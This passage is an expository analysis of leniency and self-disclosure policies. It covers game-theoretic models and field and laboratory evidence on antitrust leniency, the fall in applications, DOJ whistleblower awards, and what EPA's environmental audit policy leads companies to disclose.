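Suppose the second firm to report can still get 50 percent off after its partner has reported. A firm that stays silent and is betrayed then loses 50 instead of 100. If both firms report at the start, each expects to lose 25. Staying silent is worth 20(1 − q) − 50q and reporting is worth −25q, so silence is the better choice until q reaches 4/9 (about 44 percent). The discount for the second firm therefore makes the cartel more stable. Hinloopen and colleagues describe a warning by the economists Marvão and Spagnolo about "leniency inflation", in which a program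 loses its effect because too many firms in the same cartel qualify for reductions.

In the United States, a company that loses the race for leniency may still be treated less harshly than the rule suggests. Since 2019, prosecutors have been able to consider a company's compliance program when deciding on charges, which may improve the outcome for a company that came second. A company can also earn credit by revealing another cartel. Suppose a company is too late to get leniency for fixing the price of brake parts but discovers that it has also fixed the price of headlights. Under the Leniency Plus policy, also called "amnesty plus", it can receive immunity for the headlights and an additional reduction in its fine for the brakes. The headlight cartel's other members therefore have to worry about an investigation into brakes, even if they had nothing to do with that market. The drawback is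 that a company in several cartels may keep one secret so that it can report it later for a reduced fine.

### What the theory recommends

Economists usually model a cartel as a repeated game. A firm that undercuts the agreed price gains at first, but the other firms then go back to competing with it. The cartel lasts as long as each firm values its future share of the profits more than the quick gain from cheating. A well-designed leniency program makes cheating more attractive relative to cooperating.

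Harrington (2008) and Chen and Rey (2013) conclude that an authority should give full immunity to the first firm to report and nothing to the others, because this makes cheating as tempting as possible. In the two-firm example, suppose one firm could earn 30 by secretly undercutting its partner before the cartel collapsed. Without leniency, it would still face an expected fine of 20 for its past conduct, leaving it with 10, so it would do better to stay loyal and earn 20. With full immunity, it could undercut its partner, report the cartel at the same time, and keep the whole 30. With only an 80 percent discount, it would pay a fine of 20 and keep only 10.

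Spagnolo (2004) shows that the best policy may be to pay the first reporter a reward equal to the fines on the other members. In the example, a firm that reported alone would then gain 100 instead of 0, so it would report even if it trusted its partner completely. The firms couldn't profit by staging a confession and sharing the reward, because the reward would only equal the other firm's fine. An authority might still hesitate to offer such rewards, since defense lawyers would attack the testimony of a guilty company that stood to collect its rivals' fines. DOJ has recently started to pay whistleblowers (PYMNTS, *Race to Report*, 2026), but ordinary corporate leniency offers no such payment.

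Motta and Polo (2003) find that leniency should remain available after an investigation has opened if the firm reveals useful information. An investigation makes detection more likely, so firms that had preferred to stay silent may decide to confess. If it raised the detection probability in the example from 0.2 to 0.5, joint silence would be worth −10, and both firms would want to confess. If the program closed when the investigation opened, neither firm could then receive leniency for doing so.

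However, forming a cartel is less risky if firms know they can confess after an investigation starts, much as a tax evader benefits from being able to wait for news of a leak. In a model by Emons (2020), where firms also choose how strongly to collude, leniency after an investigation has opened can be ineffective or even counterproductive. The American rules limit this danger by accepting only one firm and closing the program once prosecutors have enough evidence, so a firm that plans to wait may well be too late to qualify.

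Gärtner (2022) shows that uncertainty about the future can make leniency extremely powerful, because each firm wants to report before its partner does. In a simplified example, both firms know that silence stops being profitable when the probability of detection reaches 0.4. Suppose the probability is now 0.38, joint silence is worth 2, and a firm loses 100 if its partner reports first. If one firm sees a 5 percent chance that its partner will get bad news first and report, waiting is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1. Reporting immediately is worth 0 if the partner has not yet reported, so the firm should report at 0.38.

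But the partner can work this out too, so the firm must now expect it to report at 0.38. At 0.36, with the same 5 percent chance that the partner will reach that point first, waiting is worth −1.2, so the firm should report there too. At 0.34 waiting is worth slightly more than 0, and the cartel holds. If the chance were 17 percent at each step, the same reasoning would justify reporting at every step down to the original detection probability of 0.2, so the cartel could collapse without either firm being close to getting caught.

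### What remains when there is no partner

The chemical company with the missing waste permit has no partner that could report it first. If a lone offender faced the same profit and fine as the cartel member, it would earn 20 by staying silent and 0 by reporting. Immunity would lead it to confess only if the detection probability rose above 0.4. A cartel member might confess at 0.2 because it also has to consider what its partner will do.

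The race to report first, the marker that reserves first place, and the extra pressure from denying leniency to everyone else all require more than one offender. Spagnolo's reward does too, because the other offenders' fines finance it. An authority could pay a lone offender from public funds, but people might then commit offences to collect the reward.

A discount and protection from lawsuits still work on a lone offender if detection is likely enough. Motta and Polo's argument also applies, because opening an investigation makes silence riskier for any offender. The authority can also make the offender race against it by withdrawing the offer once it has enough evidence, or by setting a deadline for reporting after discovery. These measures work only if the offender believes the authority might find the violation on its own, whereas a cartel member may confess mainly because it distrusts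 its partner.

Employees can partly fill the partner's role, since few companies can commit a serious violation without some employees knowing. But an engineer who reports her employer usually risks her career and may have only a fragment of the evidence, while a firm that reports its own cartel can hand over its complete records and escape a fine. A US law enacted in December 2020 reduces the career risk by forbidding employers to retaliate against workers who help with criminal antitrust investigations.

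## Has antitrust leniency produced more confessions and fewer cartels?

Competition authorities can count the firms that apply for leniency, and for many years the counts were high. DOJ was receiving about two applications a month by 2005, and South Africa's authority about three a month by 2009–10. A week before Spain opened its program in June 2008, cartel members were queuing outside the competition commission's offices to be first. *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Harrington and Chang 2015) collects these examples but argues that success should be measured by how few cartels there are rather than by how many firms apply.

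Nobody can count all cartels, because a cartel enters the data only when an authority finds it. Suppose an authority used to uncover 10 cartels a year and uncovers 15 after it introduces leniency. The number of cartels may have stayed at 100 while the share it finds rose from 10 to 15 percent, or the number may have grown from 100 to 150 while the share stayed at 10 percent. A fall in discoveries could likewise mean that there are fewer cartels or that the authority is finding a smaller share of them.

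### What the length of a cartel can reveal

Harrington and Chang (2009) proposed getting around this problem by looking at how long detected cartels had lasted. Borrell, García and colleagues explain the reasoning in *25 Years of Leniency Programs* (2019). If a new policy makes detection more likely, the least stable cartels collapse at once and never appear in the records. The remaining cartels are more stable, so the average duration of those the authority detects rises for a while.

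Suppose, with invented figures, that five cartels would last 2 years each and another five would last 10. If the authority finds them at random, the average duration is 6 years. The five short-lived cartels then dissolve because they fear a new leniency program. The average duration of the cartels found next rises to 10 years, even though half the cartels have gone.

In the long run, average cartel duration can rise because weak cartels no longer form, or fall if strong cartels break up sooner. For example, if the strong cartels that used to last 10 years now last only 4, the average falls to 4, below where it started. Researchers therefore treat a rise followed by a fall as a sign that a policy is working.

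This method works only if we can infer something about undetected cartels from detected ones. A rise in the duration of detected cartels could also be the result of better evidence. A firm that confesses hands over its files, so investigators who could once prove three years of price-fixing may now be able to prove eight.

### How leniency could increase the number of cartels

Most economic models assume that introducing leniency doesn't change the rate at which an authority catches cartels that haven't confessed. Harrington and Chang's 2015 paper drops this assumption. In their model, the chance that a cartel is penalized without a confession depends on the chance that the authority hears about it, the share of such cases that it investigates, and the share of those that it wins. Leniency cases occupy some of the staff who would otherwise work on other cases.

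Suppose the authority hears about 30 percent of cartels, investigates them all and wins 80 percent of the cases. A cartel then has a 24 percent chance of paying a penalty. Once the authority also has leniency applications to handle, it has time to investigate only half of the other cases and wins only 60 percent of them, because it can put less work into each. The chance falls to 9 percent for a cartel that no member reports. A cartel whose members trust each other is now much safer, and firms that had thought collusion too risky may try it. The authority could therefore receive many applications while the number of cartels grows.

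Hinloopen and colleagues note that this danger arises when fines are low. The danger is also greater if leniency cases take about as much work as other cases. An authority that cared only about reducing cartels could avoid the problem by turning some applicants away, but Harrington and Chang doubt real authorities do this. They cite a senior European Commission official who said his unit pursued virtually every case it thought it could prove. An authority also can't count on a bigger budget when it needs one. DOJ's antitrust caseload tends to grow in recessions, whereas its budget tends to grow when the economy does.

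### Studies of real cartels

The best-known American study, Miller (2009), examined the cartels that DOJ uncovered over a 20-year period spanning the 1993 reform of its leniency program. According to Lapenta, discoveries jumped immediately after the reform, then quickly fell back to their earlier level. Miller still found the jump after controlling for changes in the Antitrust Division's budget, the fines it imposed and the tendency of its caseload to rise in bad economic times.

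Miller interpreted the jump in discoveries as better detection and the later fall as deterrence. The jump is fairly convincing evidence that leniency exposed cartels. The fall is harder to interpret, because discoveries would also have dropped if DOJ had worked through a backlog of old cartels or if the remaining cartels had learned to hide better.

Brenner (2009) found much smaller effects in Europe. He studied 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003, comparing cases from before and after the first EU leniency program began in 1996. Fines rose and investigations became 1.5 years shorter on average, which suggests that confessing firms supplied useful evidence. But neither the number of detected cartels nor their duration increased. The 1996 program may have been too weak to have much effect because its discounts were uncertain.

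The 2002 reform, which promised full immunity to the first firm, seems to have worked better. Hoang and colleagues (2014) examined all the cartel cases the Commission decided between 2000 and 2011 and found evidence that the reform increased self-reports.

A recent EU-funded project tested whether the same reform also deterred cartels. According to CORDIS's *The Cost of Uncertaincy*, a summary on the EU's website for research results, the project collected data on 151 cartels convicted by the Commission between 1996 and 2021. The average duration of discovered cartels rose soon after the 2002 reform and later declined, as Harrington and Chang's theory predicts for a successful policy. Cartels formed after the reform lasted 65 percent less time on average than those formed before it.

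Part of that difference may come from the period the data cover. A cartel that formed in 2010 can appear in data ending in 2021 only if it lasted less than 11 years, while one that formed in 1985 could have lasted 30. Unless the analysis corrects for this, newer cartels will appear shorter-lived even if nothing has changed. The 65 percent figure is therefore encouraging, but it is not a reliable measure of how much the reform achieved.

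Another weakness of most of these studies is that they compare cases before and after a change without a control group. *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this. Cartels that affected trade between EU countries had access to leniency from 1996, but cartels that operated only within Spain did not until 2008. The paper compares changes in one group with changes in the other, a method called difference-in-differences, using 151 EU cases and 92 Spanish ones.

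The estimated duration of detected cartels rose by about 98 percent in the short run and fell by about 57 percent in the long run. The short-run group consists of cartels that formed before leniency began and ended afterwards. This group will tend to contain long-lived cartels whatever the policy, because a cartel that lasts 15 years is more likely to span any given date than one that lasts 2. This may account for some of the 98 percent increase, though the comparison between the two jurisdictions should remove changes that affected both.

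Borrell and colleagues also found that average fines rose, even after leniency discounts. Unlike Brenner, they found weak evidence that investigations took longer, probably because the authorities had more evidence to read. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether leniency stabilizes the most determined cartels, which remain undetected.

Firms also appear to learn how to use these programs. Marvão (2016) studied the reductions that the Commission granted in all its cartel cases from 1996 to 2014. The first firms to report received generous reductions, as intended, but repeat offenders received larger reductions than others. They may have known what evidence the Commission wanted, which would help investigators. But a firm that expects a large reduction each time it confesses has less reason to avoid joining another cartel.

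Firms may also respond in less visible ways. A 2022 study by Heim and co-authors, cited by Hinloopen and colleagues, found that firms bought more minority stakes in other domestic firms after their countries adopted effective leniency programs. A firm that owns part of a rival shares in the rival's losses, so it has less to gain by reporting that rival.

### Laboratory experiments

In an experiment, the researcher can see every cartel that forms, including those that would be missing from field data. Participants, usually students, play the role of firms and earn real money based on their firm's profits. The researcher randomly assigns them to a market with either leniency or ordinary enforcement.

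Most early experiments supported leniency. In Bigoni and colleagues (2012), pairs of firms faced a 10 percent chance of detection if neither reported. Leniency led to fewer cartels, more discoveries and lower prices. Leniency also worked when the reporting firm received a reward paid from its partner's fine, as Spagnolo's theory had proposed.

In 2015, the same researchers reduced the chance that the authority would detect a cartel by itself to 2 percent and then to zero, and leniency was still effective. At zero, a participant could be fined only if someone confessed, so the threat must have come from the partner. This supports the argument that distrust inside a cartel can partly substitute for detection by the authority.

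Later experiments were less favorable to leniency. Dijkstra and colleagues (2021) and Andres and colleagues (2021) let participants chat freely before setting prices, whereas most earlier studies had let them exchange only proposed prices. With free conversation, leniency deterred cartels no better than ordinary enforcement did. People who can talk can reassure each other, agree on what to do if an investigation opens, and build the trust that leniency is meant to destroy. Real cartel members usually talk freely, so these results probably deserve more weight than the earlier ones, although students who meet for an hour are very different from executives who have known each other for years.

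The details of a program also mattered. Chowdhury and Wandschneider (2018) found leniency more effective when detection was unlikely and fines were high than when detection was likely and fines were low. Clemens and Rau (2019) found that excluding ringleaders from leniency encouraged participants to become ringleaders, possibly because a leader who can't get immunity is a safer partner. This finding makes the exclusion in American law look less sensible. Hinloopen and Onderstal (2014) found leniency ineffective in ordinary auctions, which is worrying for public buyers, whose suppliers may rig bids.

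### The fall in applications

Firms began confessing less often in the mid-2010s. Lapenta reports that leniency applications fell by 65 percent between 2015 and 2021 across 51 jurisdictions with complete data. Applications fell in every region with enough cases to measure. The decline began before the COVID-19 pandemic, and by 2019 the average number of applications was 42 percent lower than in 2015.

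The numbers have since partly recovered. *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends* gives yearly changes up to 2024 for a group of jurisdictions that excludes the United States. The right-hand column below combines those changes into an index, with 2015 set at 100.

| Year | Change in applications | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 100 |
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
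| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

Authorities received 383 leniency applications in 2023, the most since 2016, according to the OECD (2025). The total fell in 2024 to more than a third below its 2015 level. Some authorities did better, including the European Commission, where applications had risen for four years in a row, according to an official cited in A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024*.

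Confessions may have fallen partly because there are fewer cartels. Lapenta considers this too optimistic, because nobody knows how many cartels remain undetected. He also finds that programs tend to receive the most applications when they are between 12 and 24 years old. A new program may need years to gain firms' trust, and an old one may already have attracted most of the firms that were willing to confess.

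### Do private lawsuits keep firms silent?

Lawyers and businesses most often blame private damages suits for discouraging leniency applications. The 2014 EU directive that protects leniency statements also made it easier for a cartel's customers to claim compensation, and member states had fully adopted it by 2017. The truck manufacturer MAN escaped all fines by reporting a European cartel, but Spanish courts have since ordered it to pay millions of euros in damages. Applicants can even be sued first, because they seldom appeal against the authority's decision, so it becomes final for them while other cartel members are still fighting it in court.

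The timing only partly supports the view that private damages suits caused the decline in leniency applications. Lapenta examined nine European jurisdictions that had recently introduced private damages rules, and applications declined in most of them. But in some the decline started before the rules took effect, and in others applications later recovered. The United States saw a similar decline without changing its damages rules. Private suits may still discourage some applicants, but they can hardly explain the whole decline.

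*Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025) reports a laboratory test of this effect with 118 participants. Pairs of students played competing firms for at least 20 rounds. In each round they could chat for a minute, which counted as forming a cartel, before choosing a price from 1 to 10. There was a 20 percent chance of an investigation, which would succeed 75 percent of the time if nobody confessed. The fine was 5, but the first firm to report paid nothing if it reported before an investigation began and 1 if it reported after.

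The researchers compared four arrangements. The first had no private damages. In the second, each firm paid half of the damages, even if it had received leniency. In the third, the firm that stayed silent paid everything. The fourth copied the "Fair Funds" that the US securities regulator uses to compensate investors. A public fund, financed by fines, paid the reporting firm's share, so victims received full compensation and the silent firm paid only its own half.

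| Arrangement | Rounds with a cartel | Members who reported | Members who reported once an investigation opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private damages | 26.5% | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| Each firm pays half | 48.3% | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| Silent firm pays all | 59.2% | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| Fund pays the reporting firm's share | 35.0% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

The reporting results are close to what theory predicts. Suppose both firms have charged the maximum price and an investigation opens. Without damages, each expects to pay 3 if both report, since one will pay the reduced fine of 1 and the other the full 5. If both stay silent, each expects to pay 3.75, so reporting is better. If each also owes damages of 4.5 whenever the cartel comes to light, reporting costs 7.5 and silence about 7.1. A confession makes the damages certain, and this small difference is enough to make silence the better choice. (These figures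 leave out a small charge for reporting and a 5 percent chance that the victims do not claim.)

The increase in cartels was unexpected, because damages make getting caught more expensive and should discourage collusion. Brisset and Peterlé suggest that damages made each student less afraid that the partner would report, and that this extra trust outweighed the higher cost of getting caught. In an earlier experiment by Bodnar and colleagues (2023), private damages instead led to fewer cartels but made those that formed more stable. Participants in the main version of that experiment could only exchange proposed prices. Both effects were much weaker when participants could chat.

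The two experiments also had different results from shifting the damages onto the firm that stays silent. This helped in Bodnar's experiment but not in Brisset and Peterlé's, where both firms could report after an investigation opened, so each had only an even chance of being the one that escaped the damages.

These results come from small samples of 12 to 20 pairs per arrangement, and the differences in reporting were clear only after the researchers controlled for other factors. A compensation fund looks promising, but it also makes collusion cheaper, and average prices with the fund were no lower than in the other two arrangements with damages.

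### Other explanations for the decline

A firm in an international cartel may have to confess to a dozen authorities, each with its own forms, deadlines and conditions. Business at OECD, which represents employers, cites the cost of these applications and the differences between programs as reasons for the decline. A&O Shearman adds the risk of liability in other jurisdictions. Both speak for firms that would like simpler rules, but the argument is plausible, since ten more jurisdictions in the OECD's data have introduced leniency programs in the past decade. It is a weaker explanation for cartels within a single country, where a firm may need to approach only one authority.

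Another possible cause is the large discounts available to firms that confess later, which Marvão and Spagnolo worry amount to "leniency inflation." They cite data showing a gradual decrease in the number of cartels convicted in the EU. But the EU's ranges for those discounts date from 2002, well before applications began to fall. The United States also saw a decline, although its leniency program has no such discounts. Overgenerous discounts may make European cartels more stable, but they can't easily explain a worldwide drop.

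Weaker detection is the explanation best supported by theory, because every applicant weighs the risk of being caught if it stays silent. The pandemic provides a rough test. In 2020 surprise inspections fell by 64 percent as authorities stopped visiting offices, and leniency applications fell by 46 percent. Inspections more than doubled the following year, but applications rose by only 12 percent. Firms may have needed time to notice that the risk had returned. But the pandemic may have reduced both figures separately, or fewer applications may have led to fewer inspections, since authorities often inspect offices after receiving an application.

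The number of cartel investigations fell by around a third from its peak early in the decade. Authorities' budgets generally grew, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason. The OECD suggests that officials may have moved to other work, such as reviewing mergers and studying digital markets. This resembles the problem in Harrington and Chang's model, except that work outside cartel enforcement takes up officials' time as well as leniency cases.

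Lapenta concludes that none of these causes is sufficient alone, which seems right. Better detection has an advantage over the other possible remedies because it would also catch some cartels whose members never confess.

### Paying employees to report

In July 2025, DOJ began offering individuals who report cartels up to 30 percent of the criminal fines recovered (*Justice Department's Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*, 2025). DOJ runs the program with the US Postal Service, so it covers violations that affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property.

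DOJ announced the first award, of $1 million, on January 29, 2026, in *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. The whistleblower had provided information about EBLOCK, which runs online used-car auctions. EBLOCK bought another auction platform in November 2020 and failed to stop a bid-rigging scheme there, which continued until February 2022. Employees of the platform shared confidential bids with another company and agreed on the most that either would pay for certain cars. EBLOCK accepted a $3.28 million fine under an agreement that postpones prosecution while it cooperates and improves its compliance.

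The award was about 30 percent of the fine, the top of the program's range. Awards start at 15 percent and are available only if the fines and other recoveries reach $1 million. A thin link to the Postal Service is apparently enough, since the conspirators in this case had sent documents by mail. DOJ does not appear to have announced another award since.

These payments could also lead more companies to confess, because they give employees a stronger reason to report first. A DOJ official spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports during the program's first months, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). He gave no figures, and the department has an interest in making companies nervous. It is too early to tell how many reports will lead to convictions, or whether more companies have applied for leniency as a result.

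### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that leniency produces confessions is strong. Lapenta cites a review by Ysewyn and Kahmann of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, which found that all but two of the investigations began with an immunity applicant. In Spain, 36 of the 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 relied on leniency applications. JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* reports that leniency or immunity applications started all three of the UK's cartel cases in 2025 and two of the Commission's three. The immunity applicant in a European case over car batteries reportedly avoided a fine of $1.13 billion.

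Cartel members had little reason to hand over evidence to the authorities before leniency existed. It is less certain how many of the cartels they have since reported had already ended, or how many the authorities would have found anyway.

The evidence that leniency deters cartels is weaker. The strongest finding, which two research teams reached using overlapping European data, is that cartels formed under leniency didn't last as long. Surveys of business people offer some indirect support. Borrell and colleagues' 2019 review describes their earlier comparison of countries, in which adopting leniency improved executives' opinion of antitrust policy by 10 to 21 percent, after accounting for earlier adoption by countries with better enforcement. But executives could think more highly of antitrust policy and still take part in cartels.

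Some European and American studies, which rest on strong assumptions, suggest that the share of cartels escaping detection has stayed high and fairly stable for decades. If these studies are right, leniency has given authorities much better evidence against the cartels they catch but has not greatly changed a cartel's odds of being caught.

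## Do environmental audit policies bring serious violations to light?

Pollution is a harder test for leniency than price-fixing, because a polluter usually has no partner that might report it first. American regulators have spent more than thirty years trying to persuade polluters to audit themselves. In Colorado, the brewer Coors paid a fine for violations that its own audit had found, which shows why many people thought companies needed a reward for auditing themselves.

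Regulators had assumed that breweries emitted only tiny amounts of volatile organic compounds, which pollute the air. Coors spent 18 months and $1.5 million on an audit and found that brewing polluted about 17 times as much as the government had thought, according to Reason's *Tastes Great! More Polluting!* No major American brewer had a permit that covered these emissions. The state later reduced Coors's fine from more than $1 million to $237,000.

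Even the reduced fine left Coors worse off than its competitors, which presumably had similar emissions but had not paid to discover them. The state learned something about the whole industry from work that Coors had paid for.

### Privilege and immunity in the states

Colorado's main business association began lobbying for legal protection in 1989, after smaller companies complained that the health department was fining them when they reported their own violations. Westword's *Pollution Absolution* reports that Coors supported the bill that followed. Colorado soon had both an audit privilege and an immunity law.

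A privilege protects a company even if it never reports what its audit found, while immunity requires the company to report the violation and correct it. Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993. By August 2001, five states had only a privilege, Rhode Island had only immunity, and 20 states had both, according to an EPA list cited in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002). Texas still offers immunity from civil and administrative penalties under all its environmental, health and safety rules. In 2020 it added a temporary program for air pollution in the Permian Basin, called "Find It and Fix It," according to Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits*.

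EPA has long opposed the broader state laws, which it calls "secrecy and amnesty" policies. Pfaff and colleagues report that EPA threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that adopted them. This was a serious threat because states do much of the permitting and enforcement under federal environmental law. EPA objects less to reduced fines, and says it will generally accept them for companies that disclose violations if the state's policy meets minimum requirements.

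The agency has good reason to worry more about secrecy. A company with a broad privilege could audit a plant, learn that it was leaking, do nothing, and keep the audit out of court when the neighbors sued. The legal scholar Dana argued in 1996 that privileges would weaken companies' incentives to prevent and fix violations. An immunity law at least ensures that the regulator hears about a violation before giving up the fine.

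### The federal policy

EPA had recommended environmental audits since 1986, but it did not promise companies lower penalties until December 1995, when it issued the Audit Policy. A company that meets the policy's nine conditions avoids the whole punitive, or "gravity", part of the fine. It must find the violation voluntarily, through an audit or compliance system, and before a regulator would probably have found it. It must then report the violation within 21 days (10 until EPA revised the policy in 2000), usually correct it within 60, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency.

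The last two conditions exclude some violations. A company can't use the policy for a violation that it has recently repeated at the same facility, or for one that was part of a pattern at its other facilities in the past five years. It also can't use the policy for a violation that caused serious actual harm, created an imminent and substantial danger, or broke an order from the authorities or an agreement with them. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the conditions, even if the company found the violation by chance.

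Industry critics complained that companies could not enforce the policy, because it was only a guideline for officials, and that EPA could still collect whatever a company had saved by violating the law. EPA has a good reason to keep that power. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a factory that knows EPA checks its smokestack every December. If companies that reported their own violations could keep the savings, the factory could turn off its pollution filter each January, "discover" the problem in November, and report it in time to escape the fine.

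The agency is more generous to companies that have just bought a facility. D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, explain that a new owner may not have to pay back savings from delayed spending, and that it gets better treatment for violations it finds through legally required monitoring. This makes sense because the buyer did not choose to break the rules.

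The policy excludes harmful violations, so a company that has already poisoned a river gains nothing by admitting it. At most, the policy can prompt companies to report dangerous practices before they hurt anyone, and only if the danger is not yet imminent.

### What companies disclosed

An audit policy might lead companies to search harder for violations, report more of what they find, or report more of the violations that do serious harm. EPA has usually judged its policy by the number of reports. In May 2000 it called use of the policy "widespread" because about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

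In a later version of *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared EPA's files on 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases that the agency had brought through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report information or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations, but 17 percent of those that EPA found itself.

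Some of the best-known disclosures came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell the authorities that it kept batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. EPA appears to have counted each battery as a separate violation. Ten other telecommunications companies then disclosed 1,300 violations, again mostly failures to report. Reporting failures still made up more than 70 percent of the total when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few large cases.

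A missing report can be serious, since firefighters need to know if a building contains acid. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines that EPA proposed before applying any discount. These averaged $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in cases that the agency handled internally and $527,236 in those it took to court. Under every law with more than a handful of disclosures, the proposed fines were also lower for disclosed violations than in EPA's internal cases. Fines are an imperfect measure of harm, partly because EPA considers the size of the company, and about half the ordinary cases had no fine on record. But the result held even when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted the missing fines as zero.

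The totals have grown since then. More than 10,000 organizations have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities since 1995, according to a 2021 EPA report cited in Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*. The table compares those disclosures with the earlier data.

| Federal law | Disclosed violations, 1994–99 | Violations in EPA's internal cases, 1994–99 | Disclosed violations, 2021 report |
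|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning and right-to-know | 72.2% | 10.6% | 55.3% |
| Hazardous waste | 9.4% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Toxic substances | 6.8% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Clean water | 6.6% | 26.3% | Under 4% |
| Pesticides | 4.7% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Clean air | 0.2% | 11.1% | 17% |

More than half of disclosures still concern violations of the right-to-know law, which requires companies to tell authorities about the hazardous chemicals they keep. Disclosures under the clean air law have risen, which is more encouraging, although some of them may also concern paperwork. Companies still rarely disclose clean water violations, which were the most common kind in EPA's own cases in the 1990s.

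### Why polluters confess to paperwork

Pfaff and Sanchirico's most convincing explanation is the rule that lets EPA collect a company's savings. Let x be the punitive share of the total fine and p the detection probability. A company that confesses pays only its savings, a share of 1 − x, while one that stays silent pays a share of p on average. Confessing is cheaper if

x > 1 − p

Suppose a company saved $2,000 by not filing a form and $60,000 by not installing a filter. Each violation carries a total fine of $100,000 and a 20 percent chance of detection, so staying silent costs an average of $20,000 per violation. Confessing costs the company what it saved, so it reports the missing form but keeps quiet about the filter unless the chance of detection rises above 60 percent.

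The total fine does not appear in the formula. If EPA doubled both the punitive part and the amount it recovered, the company would still hide the missing filter. Raising only the punitive part would help, as would better detection.

GTE's case fits this explanation closely. The company saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while EPA waived the punitive part of its fine, $2.38 million. Confessing made sense for GTE if it thought its chance of getting caught was above about 2 percent. Pfaff and Sanchirico could find the same breakdown for only seven other disclosure cases. In five of them, the company's savings were 2 percent or less of the total fine. These cases are too few to prove the explanation, and no comparable figures exist for violations that companies chose to hide.

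The cost of the repair probably also makes companies less willing to report a missing filter than an overdue form. Filing the form costs very little, but a company that confesses to the missing filter usually has to install one within 60 days. If it stays silent, it can put off the expense until someone notices.

Private lawsuits may also discourage companies from disclosing serious violations. Many environmental laws let citizens sue polluters, but generally not over a reporting failure that the company has already disclosed and corrected. Disclosing illegal emissions may therefore carry a much higher risk of a lawsuit than disclosing a missing form, which carries little. Missing forms may also be easier for auditors to find than leaks. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas facilities, and the monitoring produced between four and seven million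 pieces of data.

Another possibility is that companies already have to monitor and report many of their emissions by law, leaving little for a voluntary audit to find. Pfaff and colleagues doubt this because EPA inspectors were still finding plenty of emissions violations. But part of the reason could be that the policy gives no discount for violations found through required monitoring.

Some companies may confess to small violations to draw attention away from larger ones. Pfaff and colleagues compare EPA to a prosecutor who has less time for homicides because she must respond to every minor confession. They warn that the policy could even do harm if it diverted the agency's staff from serious violations.

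### What prompts a disclosure

Companies disclose more when they expect an inspection. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007), Toffel and Short summarize their earlier finding that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Facilities were also more likely to report violations if EPA had included them in a compliance incentive program, in which the agency urges companies in a particular industry or region to audit themselves. In one such program, EPA wrote to small steel mills about a "unique opportunity" to comply before inspections increased.

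Toffel and Short also describe a 2005 study by Stretesky and Gabriel, who compared companies that disclosed clean air violations with companies that regulators had caught. Those that disclosed were more likely to be in industries and regions with many inspections.

Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found a similar pattern among hazardous waste facilities. She combined EPA's records on about 631,000 facilities with a list of those that had disclosed violations of any kind in 2001. Only 325 facilities appeared in both. Facilities that inspectors had visited more often over the previous five years were more likely to disclose.

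These studies can't fully separate the effect of fearing inspection from that of other differences between facilities, since inspectors tend to visit facilities where they expect violations. But the results agree with one another and with Kaplow and Shavell's model. They also suggest that a regulator can't save much money by replacing inspections with self-reporting.

Stafford's study also compared state laws. It estimated that a typical facility had only about a 0.02 percent chance of disclosing a violation in 2001, and that a state immunity law roughly doubled that chance. A state audit privilege had no detectable effect. This difference is consistent with the incentives, since immunity rewards disclosure while a privilege also protects companies that stay silent. A privilege might still have led to more audits, but Stafford could not observe audits. Her evidence for immunity is also not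 very strong. When she looked only at the roughly 35,000 facilities that produced the most waste, the estimated effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Fewer inspections as a reward

Facilities that disclose violations seem to get fewer inspections, though EPA's policy doesn't promise this. Stafford estimates that a typical hazardous waste facility had a 1.87 percent chance of an inspection in 2002 if it had not disclosed a violation the year before, and a 0.04 percent chance if it had. For a typical facility with a recent record of violations, disclosure cut the chance from 15.33 percent to 0.08 percent.

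Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found a smaller reward that went to different companies. Among facilities covered by the clean air law, they matched 688 disclosers with others in the same industry with the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. After disclosing, facilities received 17 percent fewer inspections than expected. Those with clean records received 23 percent fewer, while those with recent violations had no detectable reduction.

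The disagreement matters because, if Stafford is right, companies with bad records gain the most from confessing to something trivial. They could then commit worse violations during what she calls an "enforcement holiday". Toffel and Short's result is probably more reliable because they followed facilities for several years before and after disclosure, while Stafford examined how one year's disclosures affected the next year's inspections. The results may also differ because air and waste inspectors behave differently.

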